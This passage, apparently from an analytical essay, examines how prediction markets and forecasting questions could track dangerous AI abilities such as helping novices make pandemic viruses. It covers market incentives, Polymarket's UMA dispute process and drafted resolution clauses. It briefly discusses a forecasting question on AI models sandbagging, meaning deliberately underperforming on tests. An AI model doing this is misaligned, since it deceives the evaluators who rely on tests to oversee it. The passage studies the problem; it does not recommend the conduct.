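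The second row is more worrying. Getting a chatbot to write dangerous instructions can take little effort, and if a market accepts "credible public evidence", the easiest way to win is to post the instructions. The bet would reward the harm that developers and forecasting platforms try to avoid by withholding details. A market that settles only on a developer's own report removes most of this reward, because publishing the instructions no longer settles the bet. Such a market might still give the developer an incentive to raise its rating.

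Limits on bets are therefore good protection against expensive schemes and poor protection against cheap ones. A leak costs an insider almost nothing, and $10,000 at long odds is enough to make it worthwhile. (Trading quietly on the secret would be safer than leaking it, but the public would learn less.) At these prices the leak stays profitable until the chance of being caught reaches 42.5%:

85,000 / 200,000 = 0.425

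A forger can profit by selling before the market settles, even though forgery looks unprofitable in the table because a fake report will rarely fool whoever settles the market. If the fake briefly raises the price from 10 cents to an average of 40 cents, and the forger can sell all 100,000 contracts at that price, the trading profit is $30,000, or $9,000 after costs and the average penalty. A strict settlement rule helps prevent this only if traders read it and recognise that the document doesn't satisfy it.

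Insider trading may become easier to detect. In November 2026 the CFTC adopted reporting requirements for many event contracts, with guidance on information that identifies traders, according to the National Law Review's *CFTC Finalizes Event-Contract Data Reporting Rule* (2026). The agency's chairman, Michael Selig, also signalled an interest in the problem by attaching his enforcement director's remarks on insider trading in prediction markets to his April testimony to Congress (Selig, 2026). On Polymarket's international exchange, anyone can see every trade on a public blockchain, but each trade belongs to a numbered account, and one person can open many accounts.

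The counterargument is that markets on dangerous abilities are too thin to matter. Every scheme in the table loses money in the thin market. Manifold's bioweapons markets had between four and 20 traders, who bet play money. Hanson's comparison with the stock market is also strong for an actual attack, since someone could profit far more from the effect of a pandemic or a long power cut on share prices than from a prediction market. A few thousand dollars is also unlikely to motivate a mass murderer.

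The reply is correct for now, but supporters of real-money markets want larger stakes, because these attract careful traders and make prices more accurate. Larger stakes would also make it profitable to leak information or publish a set of instructions. Two small experimental American markets, the Iowa Electronic Markets and PredictIt, accept this trade-off. CFTC staff tolerate them on conditions that include a cap on how much each trader can risk, and PredictIt's conditions also rule out questions on war, terrorism and assassination.

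### How Polymarket decides who wins

Kalshi's staff apply the rules of each contract themselves. For most of its markets, Polymarket relies on UMA, a blockchain system whose users vote to settle disputed facts. UMA is called an optimistic oracle because it accepts an answer as correct unless somebody objects.

1. Once the event has happened or the deadline has passed, a proposer submits an answer and puts down a bond, typically $750.
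2. Anyone can challenge the answer, usually within two hours, by putting down an equal bond.
3. If nobody does, the answer stands, and the proposer gets the bond back with a small reward.
4. After a first challenge, the system asks for a new proposal. A second challenge sends the question to a vote.
5. People who hold UMA's digital tokens and have committed them to the system vote in secret, with one vote per token, and then reveal their votes. The winning side in the dispute receives part of the loser's bond.

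At first anyone could propose an answer. Since August 2025 only approved proposers can, because careless proposals had caused many needless disputes. Anyone can still challenge a proposed answer.

The size of the bond affects which mistakes people correct. Suppose that a challenger stands to gain G dollars if the answer changes, and ignore the small reward for a successful challenge. Then a challenge is worthwhile if the chance of success is above:

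750 / (750 + G)

A trader with $100,000 at stake should challenge an answer if the chance of winning is at least 0.74%, while a trader with $500 at stake needs a 60% chance. The losing side of a large market will therefore challenge almost any answer. On a thinly traded question about an AI danger rating, a doubtful answer could stand because challenging it costs more than the bet is worth.

UMA token holders who vote with the minority lose a small part of their tokens to the majority. This resembles the reciprocal scoring in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, but UMA's voters can also hold bets in the market they are judging, and one person can own many tokens. In March 2025, a Polymarket contract on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States settled YES although the two countries had not reached one. A single holder had reportedly cast about five million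 tokens through three accounts, a quarter of the vote. Polymarket acknowledged that traders had not expected this result, but it did not refund them.

Voters can also choose an even split, which pays 50 cents on every contract. This can distort the price of an unlikely event even more than annulment does. Suppose traders see a 5% chance of YES, a 75% chance of NO and a 20% chance that the evidence will be too unclear to decide. If the unclear cases are void, the fair price is 0.05/0.80, or about 6%. If they pay 50 cents, it is:

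0.05 + 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.15

A reader would see a 15% chance of a dangerous ability even though traders put the chance of a clear YES at only 5%. This could easily happen, because evidence about weapons skill is often unclear.

### The president's suit

The best-known dispute of 2025 was over a Polymarket contract on whether Volodymyr Zelenskyy, the Ukrainian president, would wear a suit before July. He had worn military-style clothing in public since Russia's full-scale invasion. The contract would resolve to YES if he was photographed or filmed in a suit between 22 May and 30 June, and the resolution source was "a consensus of credible reporting".

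On 24 June Zelensky arrived at a NATO summit in The Hague in a black jacket, matching trousers and a collared shirt. Several news organisations called it a suit. Derek Guy, a well-known menswear writer, thought the outfit met the technical definition of a suit, but that many people would not see it as one in the usual social sense. A proposer submitted YES, others challenged it, and the question went to UMA's voters. Polymarket posted a clarification that credible reports had not reached a consensus. In July the voters settled the market as NO, after more than $200 million of trading.

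Everyone could see the photographs, so the dispute was entirely about wording. The rules did not define a suit, or say whether reporters had to agree that he wore one or whether it was enough that many had used the word and few had denied it. Traders who lost accused large token holders of voting for their own bets. Even without any conflict of interest, the case for NO was reasonable, because a rule that requires consensus gives no clear answer when experts disagree. The case for YES was at least as good, since a suit is ordinarily defined as a jacket and trousers made from the same cloth.

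A market on an AI danger rating could fail in the same way. Sam Altman's post about GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, was more definite than OpenAI's system card. If a Polymarket contract on that rating had relied on a consensus of credible reporting, articles that repeated the post might have led to a YES, while articles that followed the system card might have given traders a reason to challenge it. The token holders would then have voted on what "reached High" means without access to OpenAI's confidential tests or the kind of photographic evidence available in the suit case.

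## Writing a question on a forbidden ability: a worked example

Better wording could have prevented many disputes over AI danger ratings, but it can't supply evidence that nobody has published. Many people would like an answer to the question "Will AI let a novice make a pandemic virus by the end of 2028?" An author can reword it so that a judge can settle it, but most changes that make the answer clearer also move the question further from what people want to know.

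### Why the loose question fails

"AI" could mean any model or only those the public can use, with or without safeguards. "Let" could mean that the novice would have failed without the AI, or only that the AI made the work easier. A "novice" could be a schoolchild or a chemistry graduate. Nobody can be certain a virus can cause a pandemic until it has caused one. The deadline could apply to the ability, to proof of it or to the publication of that proof.

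Even with its terms defined, the question would have no clear way to resolve NO, because no number of failed attempts would prove that every novice must fail. Metaculus warns that such a question can realistically only resolve YES or be voided, which biases the forecasts. The most direct way to make it resolve YES is to commit a crime, so Metaculus would normally reject it under its rule against rewarding harm. Manifold is more permissive, but under its *Guidance for running a market*, markets that can only resolve one way may not count towards its rankings.

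Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, call the underlying problem a trade-off between rigor and relevance. Warren Hatch, chief executive of the forecasting company Good Judgment, gives a business example in Luckbox's *Combining related forecasting questions into clusters can reveal bigger-picture insights for businesses*. Managers wanted to know what market conditions would be like after the pandemic, but nobody can score a forecast of that. Forecasters can be scored on the average US tariff on Chinese imports on 31 January 2022, but few managers could plan around that number alone.

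Extra detail can even make a question misleading. In the online discussion *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful*, one participant argues that it is very hard to write unambiguous rules that also match the headline, and gives the example of a Kalshi market on student debt in which many traders lost real money.

### Three narrower questions

Karger and colleagues recommend a portfolio of questions with different weaknesses. Each should be closely related to the outcome people care about, but the questions should overlap with one another as little as possible. For the novice and the virus, three would cover most of the ground:

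- **Trial:** Will researchers publish a randomised trial by 31 December 2028 in which novices with AI are at least twice as likely as novices with only the internet to complete every core step of making a harmless virus, with a statistically significant difference?
- **Finding:** Will the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) publish a finding by 31 December 2028 that an AI model substantially helps novices make a virus that could cause a pandemic?
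- **Event:** Will anyone deliberately release a dangerous virus by 31 December 2028 that a court or official inquiry finds, by 31 December 2033, they made with substantial help from AI?

The trial question is the easiest to score, but it is about a harmless virus. It is also stricter than it looks, because it could easily resolve NO even if models truly doubled the success rate. In a repeat of Active Site's trial, if five of 76 people again succeeded with only the internet, about 14 of the 77 with models, nearly three times as many, would have to succeed for the difference to be statistically significant.

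The event question is closest to what people fear, but forecasters might wait until 2033 for an answer because it allows five extra years for slow investigations. The question belongs on a site that doesn't use real money, and even there its author would have to argue that it meets Metaculus' exception for clear public interest.

One way to check whether the trial question is worth asking is to see how much its answer would change forecasts of the event. Karger and colleagues propose an "Evidence Ratio" for this. Leaving out a small constant, it is:

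Evidence Ratio = |average forecast if YES − average forecast if NO| / average spread

The spread is the standard deviation of the forecasts under each answer. Suppose forecasters put the event at 0.6% on average if the trial question resolves YES and 0.3% if it resolves NO, with spreads of 0.5 and 0.3 points. The averages differ by 0.3 points, and dividing that by the average spread of 0.4 gives a ratio of 0.75. A question about whether the Boston Red Sox will win the World Series would score about zero, because its answer would barely change the forecasts.

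These figures are invented, but the doubling matches what the Forecasting Research Institute found for an imagined repeat trial with a fivefold effect. But its forecasters' estimates differed enormously, so the Evidence Ratio there would probably be low. In the example, spreads of 3 points each would reduce the ratio to 0.1. The ratio therefore undervalues a question when forecasters disagree about the size of a risk but agree about what would change it.

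### Draft criteria for the finding

A question writer can set detailed rules in advance or state general principles and leave the details to a later procedure. *Systematizing epistemics principles for resolving forecasts* calls the first front-loading the work and the second back-loading it. The draft below does both: it sets rules for failures that have already happened and leaves the rest to a judge.

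1. **Finding.** The question resolves YES if AISI publishes a document between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2028 concluding that at least one AI model substantially helps novices make a virus that could cause a pandemic. AISI may test the model with or without safeguards and rely on any evidence, including work with harmless viruses. Findings by other bodies do not count, except under clause 4. Later corrections do not change a YES.
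2. **Definitions, frozen on 1 January 2027.** A novice has had no more than one month of practical laboratory training. Making a virus means producing it in a laboratory, not only planning to. Substantial help makes success at least twice as likely as it would be with the internet but no AI. If AISI uses other terms, the judge decides whether its conclusion means at least this much.
3. **Precaution.** A conclusion that a model probably gives this help counts. A statement that AISI cannot rule it out, or is treating a model as if it did, does not.
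4. **Successors.** If AISI closes or hands over its biological testing, the public body that takes over this work replaces it. If AISI closes and no body takes over, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation replaces it. If the responsible body adopts a new scale, the judge compares the published meaning of each rating with clause 2.
5. **Silence.** If the responsible body publishes no qualifying finding by the deadline, the question resolves NO, whatever the reason.
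6. **Private confirmation.** Private statements do not count. One public sentence from the responsible body is enough, even without evidence.
7. **Judge.** The Forecasting Research Institute decides disputes and publishes its reasons. Its staff may not forecast on the question. If it is unavailable, the platform appoints a replacement with no stake in the outcome.
8. **Annulment.** The question is void only if AISI and the US Center both close before the deadline, no successor exists and neither has published a qualifying finding.

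### What the clauses cost

Clause 1 makes this a question about AISI's publications. Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* asks question writers whether they want to forecast a source's behaviour or the true answer, and assumes the true answer unless they specify otherwise. It also warns against depending on an organisation's exact words, using the example of a question on whether any US federal body would conclude that Covid-19 came from a laboratory in Hubei. People under pressure to make such statements often choose vague language, and forecasters then argue about whether it counts. The draft accepts any wording with the right meaning, which makes such arguments less likely but gives the judge more to decide.

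The start date prevents an old finding from settling the question. Metaculus once asked whether Facebook would add a feature explaining its news feed recommendations, unaware that Facebook already had, and resolved the question as ambiguous. The rule on corrections resembles the default at GJ Open, Good Judgment's public forecasting site, which settles questions on the first data released, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*. The rule gives forecasters a final answer, but a YES based on a mistaken finding could stand even after the finding is corrected.

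The definitions in clause 2 are clear, but AISI won't design its tests around them. It might test people with six weeks of training, or report "significant" help without giving a number. The doubling rule can also rank results badly. It would count a rise in the success rate from 1% to 2%, which adds one success per hundred people, but not a rise from 40% to 70%, which adds 30. Freezing the definitions stops anyone from moving the threshold, as it did in Mowshowitz's market. However, "the internet but no AI" may be hard to arrange by 2028 if search engines answer most questions with AI.

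Clause 3 sets the threshold at 50%. If AISI thinks there is a 55% chance that a model gives this help, it can write "probably" and the answer is YES. At 45% it would have to write something weaker, and the answer is NO, although the danger is almost the same. A government might reasonably act on a 10% chance, so the clause leaves out many warnings that matter. But counting every precaution would allow a YES even when AISI thought the ability unlikely.

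Even without clause 4, Metaculus would try to replace a defunct source with an equivalent one. Naming the replacement avoids an argument about which body is equivalent, but forecasters then have to consider how two institutions behave. The clause also leaves the judge to translate new ratings into the old definition, which caused trouble when OpenAI changed its scale in 2025.

Clause 5 supplies the missing condition for NO. *How to write forecasting questions* describes a template, used by an author who has made nearly 200 markets, with separate conditions for YES, NO and N/A. This question needs an explicit NO condition because "AISI finds no substantial help" and "AISI finds nothing" are different events. Metaculus often resolves a question as ambiguous when the available sources don't contain an answer. Annulling this question could distort the forecasts, as it could in the pandemic-agents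 market, so the draft resolves to NO if AISI reports nothing. The drawback is that a NO may mean that AISI tested a model and found it safe, kept an alarming result secret or never ran a test.

The institute named as judge in clause 7 is only a suggestion, and it would have to agree. An organisation is more likely than an individual to be available in 2029, but this one has worked with SecureBio staff on related studies and should disclose that. Appointing a judge in advance avoids having to look for one after the forecasters know who stands to lose. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet on whether a restaurant would regularly sell a cultured-meat dish for under $100 by the end of 2021. Near the deadline it was unclear what counted as "regularly", "sell" or "restaurant", and an arbiter had to settle it.

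Platforms handle such disputes differently. GJ Open may consult outside experts or void the question. If the creator of an unclear Manifold market can't be reached, three moderators must either agree on an answer or void the market. Metaculus reserves its resolution councils for questions it thinks could be among the top 1% in impact. The ban on forecasting by the judge's staff resembles Mowshowitz's promise in *Zvi's Manifold Markets House Rules* not to trade in subjective markets until the minute he resolves them. The ban also excludes some well-informed forecasters.

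Clause 8 is narrow because people who expect to lose have a reason to argue that a question is void. If the clause allowed a broader ground, such as "insufficient evidence", they could make that argument in almost any case without a clear finding. The drawback of a narrow clause is that the judge must sometimes give an answer that satisfies nobody.

### Should private confirmation count?

The first question in one question bank, *Will a Western frontier AI lab confirm an instance of unprompted strategic sandbagging*, takes the opposite approach to clause 6. Sandbagging means that a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. The question resolves YES if one of five AI developers or four named auditors confirms a case by the end of 2027. Unambiguous "credible private confirmation" from these organisations also counts, even if they don't publish the full details. If nobody reports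 a confirmed case, the question resolves NO.

The clause lets the question resolve correctly when an organisation is willing to confirm a result privately but not to publish it. This is an advantage for an ability that developers have good reason to keep quiet about. But the question doesn't specify who must receive the confirmation, how that person should check it or what forecasters may see. A forecaster who loses points or money because of a private message has no way to challenge it.

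Suppose there is a 20% chance that AISI privately reaches an alarming conclusion about viruses. If it does, it publishes the result 40% of the time and confirms it only in private another 15% of the time. Suppose also that, when there is no such conclusion, the judge has a 2% chance of accepting a false or misunderstood message. Then:

Public findings: 0.20 × 0.40 = 8%

True private confirmations: 0.20 × 0.15 = 3%

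False private confirmations: 0.80 × 0.02 = 1.6%

Accepting private messages would raise the chance of YES from 8% to 12.6%, but about a third of the additional YES answers would be wrong. These numbers are invented, and a careful judge might make fewer mistakes. The clause allowing such messages would help least when secrecy is strictest, so it suits questions about sandbagging better than questions about weapons. An auditor may be free to confirm in general terms that a model behaved oddly, while an official who confirms a classified weapons result may be breaking the law.

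The single public sentence in clause 6 is a compromise that lets AISI withhold its evidence while giving every forecaster the same information at the same time. However, AISI must be willing to write that sentence.

The draft needs a successor rule because an organization it names can be renamed. A question in the question bank names the "US AI Safety Institute", which already had a new name when the question opened.

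### Will evidence settle it?

Because silence counts as NO, the main question will almost certainly get an answer. Forecasters also need to know whether that answer will be based on evidence, so the question should have a companion: "Will AISI publish a conclusion by 31 December 2028, in either direction, on whether an AI model substantially helps novices make a virus that could cause a pandemic?" A finding that none of the models AISI tested gives such help would count as a conclusion, but a statement that it "cannot rule out" such help would not.

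Suppose forecasters put the main question at 12% and the companion at 30%. They expect:

- an alarming conclusion: 12%
- a reassuring conclusion: 30% − 12% = 18%
- no conclusion: 100% − 30% = 70%

Of the 88% chance of NO on the main question, 70 points come from the companion question's forecast that AISI will reach no public conclusion. A reader who saw only the main question might therefore find the 88% too comforting. If AISI does reach a public conclusion, the chance that it is alarming is 12/30, or 40%. The chance that the ability exists could be higher than 40% if AISI is more willing to publish good news than bad. The two questions also provide a check on the forecasters, because the main question can never be more likely to resolve YES than the companion.

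Metaculus has a format for this, called the conditional pair. The companion question would be the "parent" and the main question the "child", and forecasters would enter the 40% directly. If AISI published no conclusion, the platform would annul that forecast.

The companion question should repeat every definition in full. Metaculus advises against criteria that depend on another question, because readers then skip terms that matter. The companion should also be about AISI's publications, not about whether "this market" will get a proper answer, since Manifold may leave self-referential markets out of its rankings.

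### Six possible futures

Metaculus advises authors to imagine cases that the rules don't cleanly cover. The table applies the draft to six.

| What happens by the end of 2028 | Main question | Companion | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI finds that a model makes novices three times as likely to succeed | YES | YES | The finding may be mistaken |
| AISI writes only that it "cannot rule out" substantial help | NO | NO | A serious warning looks like silence |
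| AISI adopts five levels and puts a model on level 4, "large help to untrained people" | Probably YES | YES | The judge must decide whether "large" means at least double |
| AISI gives ministers an alarming classified result and publishes nothing | NO | NO | The answer is the opposite of what AISI believes |
| Nobody tests any model for this ability | NO | NO | NO gives no information about the ability |
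| AISI finds substantial help, but the US Center finds none | YES | YES | The US Center may be right |

If the two bodies swapped their conclusions in the last row, the main question would resolve NO. Requiring both bodies to agree would make a false YES less likely, but either could then prevent a YES by staying silent.

An author could publish the table with the question. GJ Open doesn't generally rule on hypothetical cases, so that it can consider all the details of the real one. That freedom is valuable when events are hard to foresee, as in a war. But these six futures are foreseeable, and versions of several have already happened, so forecasters should know how the question would be settled in each before they make a forecast. The judge would still have some freedom, because the real statement will rarely match the example exactly.

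The table also shows that the pair of questions can't distinguish a public warning, a secret result and a complete lack of testing, because all three produce NO on both. On a platform that allows several answers, the author could fix part of this by giving the companion four options: an alarming conclusion, a reassuring one, only an inconclusive statement, or no statement. If AISI published several statements, the most alarming conclusion would count. Forecasters could then distinguish a warning from silence. They could distinguish a secret result from a lack of testing only if AISI also disclosed that it had run a test, and the existence of the test may be classified too.
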